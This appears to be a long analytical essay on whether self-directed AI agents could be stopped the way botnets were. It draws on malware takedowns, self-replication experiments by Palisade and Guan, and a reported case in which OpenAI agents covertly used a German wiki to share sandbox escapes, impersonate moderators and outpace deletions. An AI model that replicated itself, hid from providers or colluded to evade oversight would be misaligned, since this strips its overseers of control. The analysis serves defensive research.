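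Sality's occasional attacks on websites show how much of the botnet's behavior came from its one operator. On 25 February 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the bots flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv. In September 2023 they attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, using a program that the operator had compiled seconds before he uploaded it. CrowdStrike suspects he had a personal grievance, perhaps over a transaction. The bots could not have picked either target themselves, because their program contained nothing about political events or personal disputes.

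An operator could also outlast his botnets. CrowdStrike identifies Peter Levashov, whose arrest ended Kelihos in 2017, as the main figure behind Storm and Waledac too. If that is right, he remained the main figure for ten years while the infected machines, the protocol and the program all changed.

### What a sinkholed bot goes on doing

Sinkholing changes the addresses a bot knows but not its program. Kaspersky reported in early 2012 that the machines from the first Kelihos takedown were no longer receiving commands, so they were sending no spam. After the second takedown, it noted that many computers in both botnets were still infected, and called the sinkhole a temporary solution because nobody could run it forever.

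Infected machines can also be useful to other criminals. Martin reported that after the Sality operation, David Watson, a director at the Shadowserver Foundation, said infected machines could still give attackers a foothold inside organisations.

Whether the harm stops depends on what the task needs from outside the infected machine. A spam bot stops working because it needs new text and addresses. The plug-ins already on a ZeroAccess machine had their own servers, so they could keep running.

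EggJagger, the program Sality used to swap cryptocurrency addresses, may keep working after the operator is cut off. If it stores the operator's addresses, as seems likely, a sinkholed machine can keep diverting payments to them, and the operator can spend the money without contacting the botnet.

| Botnet | Activity | What it needs from outside | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Sending spam | New text and addresses | Stops |
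| Gameover ZeuS | Stealing bank logins | A proxy that leads to the gang | The program may still capture logins, but the gang gets none |
| ZeroAccess | Click fraud | The plug-in's own server | Continues until someone shuts that server down |
| Sality | Swapping cryptocurrency addresses | Probably nothing | Probably continues |

Operators can still reach an idle bot, but not one that defenders have cut off. SecureWorks found that ZeroAccess's idle machines became active again in 2015 after the operators sent them new server addresses. Sinkholed machines could not have received those addresses.

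P2Pinfect, a more recent peer-to-peer botnet, copied itself from server to server with no apparent aim beyond spreading, until an update added ransomware and a cryptocurrency miner (Bill, 2024, *From dormant to dangerous*). If defenders had cut it off from its operator before that update, they would have prevented the extortion but not the infections.

The first premise therefore needs a small correction. Cutting the command channel reliably stopped the operator from giving new orders, but it stopped only the damage that depended on them.

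### Mozi and the signing key

An operator can also be cut off when someone else captures the command channel, and Mozi is the clearest case. After its discovery in 2019, this botnet infected more than 1.5 million routers, cameras and similar devices, according to The Record. Its bots joined the distributed hash table that BitTorrent users use to find one another, and recognised fellow bots by ID numbers that began with the same few bytes.

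Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, explain how orders travelled. When one Mozi bot asked another for addresses, there was a one-in-three chance that the reply would contain the operator's configuration file instead. If every bot it asked already had the latest file, the chance that it had received the file after *n* requests was:

1 − (2/3)<sup>n</sup>

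That is 87% after five requests and 98% after ten. The exchange involved no server, but someone still had to write and sign the file.

China arrested Mozi's creators in 2021, The Record reports, but the botnet kept running for two more years. Its activity then collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. ESET's *Who killed Mozi* traces the collapse to a command that the security company observed on 27 September. The sender transmitted it eight times, telling the bot to download an update. The update shut down and replaced the original program, turned off some services and blocked several network ports. It kept the same foothold on the device, so the machines were technically still infected, but the new program did very little.

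Whoever sent the order signed it with the correct private key. ESET suggests that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. Someone who had stolen the key could have produced the same signature, but the update also closely resembled Mozi's original source code, which makes an outsider less likely.

A signing key does well on the four tests for a chokepoint. Every bot obeys commands signed with it, there is usually only one, and the operator cannot easily replace it, because bots that carry the matching public key would reject an update signed with anything else. But the key is hard to reach, because it is a short file that the operator can hide or copy, and defenders normally get it only by finding him. Mozi's bots kept running after the arrests until a signed message stopped them.

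A signed message could in principle have stopped Kelihos, ZeroAccess and Gameover ZeuS too. If police had obtained the ZeroAccess key in 2013, they could have sent 1.9 million computers a plug-in that disabled the other plug-ins. They would still have faced the usual legal objections to running software on other people's machines.

### Do newer peer-to-peer botnets have controllers?

These cases are fairly old, and botnet designs have changed. The most decentralized-looking recent example is probably Kazuar, a spying program that Microsoft's *Kazuar* (2026) attributes to Secret Blizzard, a hacking group working for the Russian state. Infected machines in a victim's network hold elections. Each calculates a score:

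score = time running ÷ number of interruptions

The machines elect a leader by dividing each machine's running hours by its number of interruptions, which include reboots and logoffs. The highest score wins, so a machine that has run for 600 hours with six interruptions scores 100 and loses to one that has run for 400 hours with two, which scores 200. The other machines then stop communicating with the outside world. Only the leader contacts the operators' server, by default once an hour, and it passes on any tasks meant for the others. If the leader shuts down, the rest elect a new one.

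Kazuar's infected machines vote on which of them collects the operators' orders, so the botnet can survive the loss of any one machine. It still depends on the operators to decide what the orders are. If defenders cut it off, Kazuar would keep spying for a while, because it can log keystrokes and gather files on a preset schedule. The operators would not receive the results, which Kazuar encrypts and stores on the victim's disk until it can send them.

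KadNap is closer to an ordinary criminal botnet. Lumen's *Silence of the hops* (2026) reports more than 14,000 infected devices, mostly Asus routers. A service called Doppelganger rents them to criminals who want to disguise where their traffic comes from. The bots search BitTorrent's distributed hash table to find a command server, much as Storm's bots searched Overnet. Three or four such servers were active at a time.

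In a genuine network of this type, the last machine in a search changes over time. In every KadNap sample since August 2025, Lumen found the same two machines at the end of the search, just before the command servers. Because every bot studied passed through these two machines, they are a good candidate for a chokepoint. Lumen has blocked traffic to the control infrastructure, but it can do so only on networks it runs or protects, and it is unknown how quickly the operators could substitute other machines.

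Other recent designs make the channel harder to seize, but a person still issues the orders. TuxBot, which Palo Alto Networks analysed, has several fallback channels, including peer-to-peer gossip that carries signed orders. Aeternum stores its orders on the Polygon blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, so there is no server or domain to confiscate. According to SecurityWeek, the operator still writes each order through a web panel. The bots read the ledger through public gateways, which might be easier to block than the ledger itself.

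So the newer evidence is consistent with the first premise. All four systems have someone who issues orders, and the bots would lose most of their use if a defender cut them off from that person.

### Worms that needed no orders

A self-directed agent is supposed to keep working when it is cut off from its operator, but plenty of simple programs have done so too, starting with the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers, by a rough estimate a tenth of the internet. It got in through a bug in one network program, a debugging feature in the standard mail program, and weak passwords. Morris had no way to stop it. A friend posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they spread slowly because the worm had disrupted the network.

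System administrators stopped the worm by disconnecting their machines, analyzing its code and closing the security holes it used. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere circulated fixes within about a day. The worm ran only on two types of computer with one family of operating systems, and it had no other way to break into a machine once administrators had applied the fixes.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, infected more than 200,000 Windows computers within days of its release on 12 May 2017. It used outside servers to handle ransom payments but spread and encrypted files without instructions. Before doing either, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web domain and quit if it got an answer. Its creators may have meant this check to detect analysts' laboratories, where a simulated internet often answers every request.

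Nobody had registered the domain. Marcus Hutchins, the MalwareTech researcher who had also monitored Kelihos from inside, bought it that afternoon for about $10 to study the worm's traffic. He found out only afterwards that he had switched the worm off. The domain happened to meet all four criteria for a chokepoint: every copy of the worm checked it, there was only one, anyone could buy it, and the worm's creators had no way to give existing copies a different one.

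The attackers or others could still release new copies of WannaCry. Altered versions appeared within days, some with a different kill-switch domain, which researchers also registered. Microsoft's patch offered more lasting protection. Two months before the outbreak, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and on the day after the outbreak began it had fixes available even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Machines without the patch remained exposed, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC.

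Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, was built to work where its operators could not reach it. It spread on USB sticks and across local networks into industrial plants with no internet connection, and looked for Siemens controllers attached to particular kinds of motor drive. When it found them, it changed the speed of the motors, which at Natanz in Iran turned uranium centrifuges. It may already have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges by the time it was discovered. Defenders redirected its two command domains in July 2010, but the sabotage did not depend on them. By the end of that year Microsoft had patched the four previously unknown Windows flaws that Stuxnet used. Stuxnet was also programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

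Patching worked against all three worms because they followed fixed logic. One captured copy contained every method the worm would use, so analysts could list the flaws it exploited and software makers could fix them. Each fix then protected a machine against every copy. WannaCry, for example, would fail against a patched computer no matter how many times it attacked. The patches did not remove the worm from infected machines, and owners were slow to install them, but the defenders' task was finite.

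So the second premise is true even of programs with no intelligence. An AI model could also look for another way in after a vulnerability is patched, as the experimental worms that choose a method for each target do. It might also repair a mistake like WannaCry's domain check, which WannaCry itself could not do.

### Self-direction, decentralization and coordination

Morris's worm ran on its own, but it could not choose its next steps in any useful sense. Under a stricter definition, a system is *self-directed* if, given a goal, it works out its next steps itself, including in situations its maker did not provide for, and keeps going without further orders. Worms such as Morris's and Stuxnet met only the last of these conditions. Stuxnet did no damage in a factory with the wrong controllers, because its makers had written no instructions for that factory.

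Self-direction describes how a single program makes decisions. It implies neither decentralization nor coordination, though people often confuse the three. A group is *decentralized* if it can keep working after losing any one machine. Its members *coordinate* if what one does depends on messages from another.

Each copy of WannaCry searched for victims by itself, so the worm spread in a decentralized way without coordination. Machines infected with Kazuar coordinate closely but are not self-directed. The ZeroAccess delivery network linked nearly two million computers without a central server, and none of them chose what to deliver.

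The reverse combination, agents that direct themselves but run in one place, is also common. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which agents running on its model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. People set the goals and stepped in at only a few points, but every agent needed Anthropic's servers, so the company stopped them by closing the accounts.

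Methods of commanding a group of agents differ mainly in who decides the next step, and this largely determines what a takedown aimed at the operator would achieve.

| Arrangement | Who picks the next step | Example | If defenders cut off the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | The operator | Most botnets | Only old tasks continue |
| Tiers | The operator, through relays | Kelihos | Only old tasks continue |
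| Peer-to-peer | A hidden operator, through the members | Sality | Only old tasks continue |
| Standalone | The author, in advance | Stuxnet | Everything continues, but nothing new begins |
| Swarm | The members, among themselves | Proposed for AI agents | Work continues and can change |
| Shifting | Varies, as the group switches between arrangements | Proposed for AI agents | Depends on the arrangement at the time |

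A peer-to-peer botnet and a swarm can look identical from outside because the machines in both exchange messages without a visible server. In the botnet, a hidden controller writes the orders and the members pass them along. The members of a swarm would make decisions themselves, for instance by voting, so there would be no controller to find and no signing key that would let its holder stop the others.

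An AI agent could take the place of a human operator. If one agent directed a thousand simple bots, they would fall idle when cut off from it, just as they would with a human operator. If the thousand were capable agents themselves, one of them could take over as operator, much as Kazuar's machines replace a leader that shuts down. Kazuar's new leader still has to collect its orders from the operators, but a capable agent could write the orders itself.

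The second premise therefore holds for a self-directed agent or a swarm, provided the agents can still run their models, but it fails for any agent that waits for a controller, however intelligent that agent is.

### A command server back in six minutes

An operator can also use AI to frustrate a takedown without any decentralization. Trend Micro describes a lone criminal who controlled eight computers, all in one dental clinic, through an ordinary command server. When firewalls and antivirus programs began to block its connections, he had Google's Gemini model summarise the old setup in a two-page guide. On 23 March 2026 he told the model to study the guide and move the server, which took six minutes.

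The new server was running six minutes later, but the botnet was not. The session logs give the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The operator gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | He returns from a break, and the AI reports that no bots have connected |
| 15:12 | The AI finds that traffic is being split between the old server and the new one |
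| 15:22 | He shuts the old server down, and the AI confirms that every bot is back |

Recovering the bots took two hours and 40 minutes, more than 25 times as long as setting up the server. The operator was away for about an hour and a half of that, during which the problem remained unsolved. The AI planned and debugged the move with little help, but it needed him to start the task and turn off the old machine. The often-quoted figure of 11% for his contribution measures his share of the text in a month of logs, so it understates how much the AI depended on those few instructions.

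Even so, seizing a server accomplishes less in this case. The operators of Gameover ZeuS and ZeroAccess needed hours or days to bring a replacement online, whereas one man with an AI assistant and about five kilobytes of text files could set up a working server in minutes. Because he can replace the server that quickly, it fails the fourth test for a chokepoint, even though all his bots depend on it.

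A seizure would have been harder to recover from than this planned move, though how much harder depends on what the police took. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was dividing the bots' traffic between the two machines, so the bots evidently reached the server through a route there. If police had seized only the old server, he could probably have attached a new one to the same route, and the bots would have connected to it. If Cloudflare had also closed the route, a new server would have been useless until he found another way to reach the eight computers.

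Trend Micro therefore advises defenders to block traffic at the network level whenever they remove a server, and to watch for attempts to reconnect. The AI model was another possible target, because the operator ran it through Google's service. He had got around many of its restrictions, but not all, by describing himself as an authorised security tester. When he asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself and infect as many machines as possible, the model refused, and he moved on to something else.

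## What self-directed agents still depend on

The criminal who moved his command server in six minutes relied on Google for the model that did most of the work. A self-directed agent doesn't need orders, but it needs a model to choose its next steps, a computer to run on and, usually, someone to pay for both. The argument's third premise is that none of these is a chokepoint. A chokepoint would have to be something every agent needs, and it would also have to be scarce, within defenders' reach and slow to replace.

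Whether that is true depends largely on where the model runs. Some agents send every decision to a commercial model on a company's servers. Others have their own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on rented or hijacked machines.

### An agent in 50 kilobytes

An agent that uses a commercial model needs to copy very little data to replicate itself. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, sends text to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Anyone can download the program, and one OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that contain its personality, instructions and notes. In March 2026, the pseudonymous writer Egg Syntax argued in *Personality Self-Replicators* that such an agent could easily copy itself by putting these files on another server and starting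 OpenClaw there.

An owner might have good reasons to ask her agent to copy itself, but Egg Syntax was worried about copies that nobody supervises. The copies best at spreading would become more common, and chance changes to their files could make some of them spread even better. Egg Syntax compared the likely harm to that of computer viruses, mostly scams, spam and the use of other people's computing power, and did not consider these agents a likely threat to humanity's survival.

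Such an agent can do nothing without outside companies, and Egg Syntax described four ways to shut it down:

1. **Hosting.** The company that runs the server can switch it off. This is harder if the agent hides its location or runs on a network of machines with no single owner.
2. **Model access.** The company that supplies the model can refuse the agent's requests. The agent may then switch to another supplier or make its requests look ordinary.
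3. **Money.** Banks and card companies can block its payments. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, and agents might adopt new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones.
4. **Software flaws.** Defenders can use a security hole in the agent's software to disable it, until its developers fix the hole.

Hosting fails two of the four tests. Every agent needs a server, but almost any server will work, including the free ones some companies offer, and the agent can move to a new one in minutes. Software flaws are also an unreliable target. By March 2026, OpenClaw's code had about 51,000 public forks, so a flaw in one version might not exist in another.

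Model access is a much better point of intervention. In the discussion of the essay, Egg Syntax put the chance of serious harm from these agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. One reason was that only a few companies sold models good enough to work unsupervised for long, and those companies could intervene. A commenter objected that this could not stop an agent that was able to switch suppliers or fall back on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

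The objection about switching suppliers depends on whether the suppliers cooperate. Suppose that five companies sell a good enough model, and that each has a 90% chance of recognising and blocking a particular agent. These figures are invented for illustration. If the companies work independently, the chance that all five block it is:

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59

About 41% of agents would therefore still find a supplier. If the companies told one another about every agent they caught and all acted on the warning, one detection would be enough. The chance of at least one is:

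1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.99999

The companies are equally good at detection in both cases. Cooperation turns five separate obstacles into something close to a chokepoint.

### What account bans did to a spying campaign

A company can cut off agents that use its model, as Anthropic did after detecting a spying campaign in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the agents typically worked for hours between human approvals. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours on a stage that a person reviewed in two to ten minutes. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests a second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

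After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them. Some reports mistakenly give ten days as the time Anthropic took to detect the campaign. Anthropic gives no figure for how long the agents had been working before detection.

Model access passed the first three tests in this case because all the agents depended on one company's model, Claude. Whether it passed the fourth is less certain. The group could have opened new accounts or moved to another company's model, and Anthropic could see only how its own model was used. Unlike the team behind Operation Tovar, Anthropic also acted in stages, closing one account after another, which gives an attacker time to prepare a replacement.

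The bans also did not undo all of the damage. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account on the victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Those teams could keep using that access without Claude, much as a ZeroAccess plug-in could keep running on a sinkholed computer.

Bans like these are routine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week, and these were only a subset of its bans. It also banned the accounts in every case it described in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

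One of those cases exposes a weakness in this method. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole several API keys, the codes that give software access to a model at the customer's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that they used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An agent with a stolen key would look like a paying customer and would need no money or account of its own. The key would work until someone noticed the theft and cancelled it.

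The most capable models are easier to protect because companies can limit who has access to them. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that in May 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that OpenAI offered versions of its models with fewer safeguards only to vetted cyber defenders. An agent that needs such a model is relatively easy to cut off. Weaker models are available from many more places, and some have no supplier who could refuse access.

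### A worm that brings its own model

Jonas Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses one of these open-weight models. The model is from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes releasing the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices.

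In an average run, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and placed working copies of itself on 20.4. Across all runs, 306 of its 954 attempts (32%) produced a new copy. It was slow compared with earlier worms, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

The researchers had made the network easier to attack than most. They had planted at least one security weakness in every machine, no machine had antivirus software, and every machine could contact every other. A real network would have some machines with no known weakness and some that the worm could not reach.

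Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs. Copies of the worm on the other 28 could not run the model, so they sent requests to a machine that could. If one GPU machine became unavailable, the copies would use another.

Within one company's network, those five machines look like a chokepoint. Every copy of the worm needs at least one of them, the company's administrators can unplug them, and the worm cannot turn an ordinary office computer into a replacement. They resemble Sality's super peers, the few bots that relayed orders to the rest, but would be harder to replace.

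The main experiment did not test this. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their simulated networks, so they answered the worm's requests from a shared pool. No copy lost access to a model, whichever machines the worm had captured. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm managed to install the model and start a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. If it made one independent attempt on each of five GPU machines, the chance that all five would fail is:

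(1 − 0.688)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.003

A worm that broke into all five would therefore almost certainly have a model of its own, and defenders would have to find every machine running one.

Guan and colleagues write that there is "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation", which is a fair description of the design. They also make the stronger claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. But the infected GPU machines are a subset, and if defenders disconnected all of them, the remaining copies would have no model for choosing their next steps. Gameover ZeuS also had no single point of control, and defenders stopped it by closing several points at once.

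But the worm may also use machines outside the company. The researchers assumed that it had already captured GPU machines elsewhere before it entered the company, so the company would have to block connections to those as well, which it could do at its own firewall. Nobody has such a firewall for the wider internet, and the types of GPU used in the experiment have sold in the millions.

The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, so an off-switch inside the program would not be much use. The researchers therefore put all their safety controls outside the machines it could alter.

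### Palisade's copying experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked the narrower question of whether an agent can break into a server and set up a working model there. In each run, an agent received one written instruction to do this. The run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table gives the results for the first target. The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number before "B" is their size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

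| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate, all runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
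| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

Palisade leaves refusals out of its headline rates, which makes sense for measuring ability. Someone who wanted to spread an open-weight model could train it not to refuse.

The agents running on Claude and GPT models copied the largest Qwen model instead of themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights are on their companies' servers. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 applies only to the first step, after which the new copy has Qwen's abilities. In a takedown, Anthropic could ban the account of an agent that runs on Claude, but the ban would not affect any Qwen copies that the agent had already set up.

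Those copies could continue the process, though less reliably. Copies of the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again without refusals. In another demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

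Palisade simplified the task in several ways. Each target had no defences and one simple security flaw. That flaw led to a login for the whole machine, which is rare on real websites. The agent was given the target's address. Most importantly for the third premise, every target had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. Palisade expects finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs to be the main bottleneck in the wild, but it did not test whether an agent could find them.

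Both commercial and open-weight models have improved since these tests. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81%. Today's models would probably do better on the same targets, but they would not by themselves make suitable servers more common.

### How large a copy is and who would notice it

Model weights take up far more space than ordinary malware. WannaCry was a few megabytes. The largest model that Palisade's agents copied was about 119 gigabytes, and the largest models in use are several times bigger. The table gives the minimum time to send different files over a slow home connection and a fast office one. It assumes 4 megabytes for WannaCry and one byte per parameter for the 27-billion-parameter model, about the same ratio as the 119-gigabyte model.

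| What moves | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent's text files | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | Almost nothing |
| WannaCry | About 4 megabytes | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| A model with 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
| A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 2 hours |

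The servers that can run the model often belong to people who work with AI, for whom large downloads and busy GPUs are normal. A transfer of 119 gigabytes out of a dental clinic would be easy to spot, but the clinic's computers could not run the model. Palisade's agents also moved the weights in several ways, so defenders could not rely on a single warning sign. A complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade cites a figure from the security company Mandiant that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

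Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-parameter model outperformed a model more than four times its size, and Palisade writes that the smaller models it tested can run on the best consumer graphics cards. As models of this size improve, more machines will be able to host a useful agent.

Blocking one source of the weights would not stop the agent from spreading either. In some runs, it downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, without being told to. Hugging Face could remove the file, but in most successful runs the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already using, so every infected GPU machine can supply the weights for the next one.

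### Renting a computer and proving who you are

An agent that does not break into computers has to rent them. For a while, identity checks seemed likely to prevent this. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, divided self-replication into 20 types of task, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. Given ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 types. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports findings from that period that models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread, but struggled with identity verification and could not complete the whole process.

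AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 types of task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests included passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. The leading models were now best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing themselves on a machine and staying there.

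AISI does not score identity checks separately, and its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. It judged that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, but its results make it risky to rely on identity checks as a barrier. In 2026 the worm and Palisade's agents completed the later stages of replication, installing a model and starting a new copy, on targets chosen for the purpose. They never faced an identity check because they took over machines instead of renting them.

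Real checks may also be easier to pass than AISI's. Even large cloud companies often verify little more than a means of payment when a customer opens an account. They could ask for more before renting out GPUs, and this would affect far fewer customers than checking everyone who rents a small server. An agent could get round a stricter check by persuading or paying a person to open the account, and some people would help for free because they like the idea of independent agents.

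A hosting company can still switch off a machine once it knows what the machine is doing. Palisade's four-machine chain ran on servers from three commercial providers, any of which could have interrupted it. But a group of agents spread across many providers would survive losing one provider, and replacing a server can take very little effort. Anthropic describes a spying group, probably connected to the Russian state, that used AI to register web domains and set up servers for its phishing emails. The group also used disposable servers to deliver its malware.

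### Can defenders cut off an agent's money?

Rented GPUs are expensive enough to make money a real constraint. In May 2026, according to Palisade, a single GPU that could run its smaller models cost $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair needed for the largest cost $5 to $8. For a 30-day month, that comes to:

- $720 to $1,440 for a smaller model
- $3,600 to $5,760 for the largest

An agent that runs all the time has to pay every month for each copy that has its own GPUs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that today's agents generally depend on computing power and tools that a person provides. An agent that could reliably earn money and buy computing power with it could outlast the person who started it.

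People have tried to make agents pay for themselves by having them do odd jobs, bet on prediction markets and issue cryptocurrency tokens. According to Egg Syntax, many of these attempts fail, but some succeed. An agent can work for much less than a person because it only has to cover its running costs.

Whether defenders could cut off this income depends on how the agent receives and spends it. Only a few companies run the main card networks, and they can block a card quickly. Most agents with a card use their owner's, so the owner can cancel it. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can receive payments without a bank's permission. To rent a server, it may still need an exchange or a cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency, and those businesses can ask for identification.

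ZeroAccess's operators gave up after police and Microsoft disrupted their fraud income. An agent that needs money only to keep running would have no reason to give up while it could still pay for a server. If its income ended, it would stop running once it could no longer pay, unless it moved to a cheaper machine or used someone else's account.

Guan and colleagues emphasise that each new infection by a worm on hijacked hardware costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the electricity and the GPUs. In a population that includes such worms, therefore, not every agent depends on money.

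### Which dependencies pass the four tests

The answer differs from one kind of agent to another:

| Kind of agent | Dependency | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one of the strongest commercial models | Model access | Yes, if the suppliers act together | A few companies control it, and the agent cannot work without it |
| Needs one of the strongest commercial models | Server | No | Almost any server will do |
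| Needs one of the strongest commercial models | Payment | No | A stolen key can charge someone else |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs | The weights | No | Anyone who has a copy can make another |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs | GPU rental | Partly | Hosting companies can refuse or disconnect a customer, but there are many of them |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs | Payment | Partly | Card companies are few and can act quickly, but cryptocurrency offers a way round them |
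| Spreads an open-weight model inside one company | Machines with GPUs | Yes, if the company also blocks GPU machines outside | There are few, and the company controls them |
| Spreads an open-weight model across the internet | Machines with GPUs | No | There are too many, with too many different owners |
| Spreads an open-weight model across the internet | Payment | No | The victims pay |

The third premise is therefore false for agents that need a leading commercial model. It is close to true for agents that can spread an open-weight model across the internet, although the need for suitable GPUs would limit how many machines could run it.

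An agent may not stay in one row of the table. Egg Syntax expected the early cases to use commercial models and later ones to run open models themselves as those models improved. An agent could also use a commercial model for difficult tasks and keep an open-weight model in reserve. The open-weight model would serve the same purpose as Gameover ZeuS's backup domains. Banning the agent's account would leave it less capable but still running, so defenders would have to cut off its account and its GPUs at the same time to stop it.

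## Whether agents that coordinate can be disrupted through their messages

Defenders who cannot cut off every agent's account and GPUs may still be able to tamper with the messages that cooperating agents exchange, much as they poisoned botnets' peer lists. Poisoning worked because bots had to cooperate and could not tell a genuine bot from a fake one. Agents that share work similarly have to find one another and believe some of what the others tell them.

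This seems to put the agents in a dilemma:

1. Agents that share work need a channel that other agents can find, and they have to act on what they read there.
2. Defenders can find the same channel and plant false messages in it.
3. Agents that never communicate avoid this attack, but they cannot share discoveries or divide up the work.

If all three claims are true, defenders can either disrupt the group or face scattered, weaker agents. There is now some evidence to test the claims against, because agents at the AI company OpenAI set up shared message boards without permission in two incidents in 2026.

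### A message board on a forgotten wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave many agents timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. The agents could read web pages but were not supposed to write anything. They found a way to post on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German programming site with only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September by researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, documents roughly 18,000 posts. The agents traded answers, asked one another for help and shared ways around their restrictions.

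The OpenAI agents that discussed escaping their sandbox on a public wiki had no command server, and nobody assigned them roles. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counted 3,700 names the agents gave themselves over six weeks. It is still unclear how so many of them found the same obscure site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggested that training might have taught the model where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

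A human moderator began trying to remove the posts on 2 June but failed. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". According to CPO Magazine, the agents made backups faster than the moderator could delete them.

The wiki received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. If they are right, the company that ran the agents' model could stop them within a day, although the wiki's moderator could not stop them by attacking their channel.

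The moderator only deleted messages, though, which is closer to seizing a server than to poisoning a peer list. Anyone could edit the wiki, so someone could have posted wrong answers under an agent's name. The agents did something similar when they impersonated the site's moderators.

### How outsiders traced the agents

OpenAI has since confirmed its role, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported. The earlier evidence was circumstantial but strong. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reported that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses.

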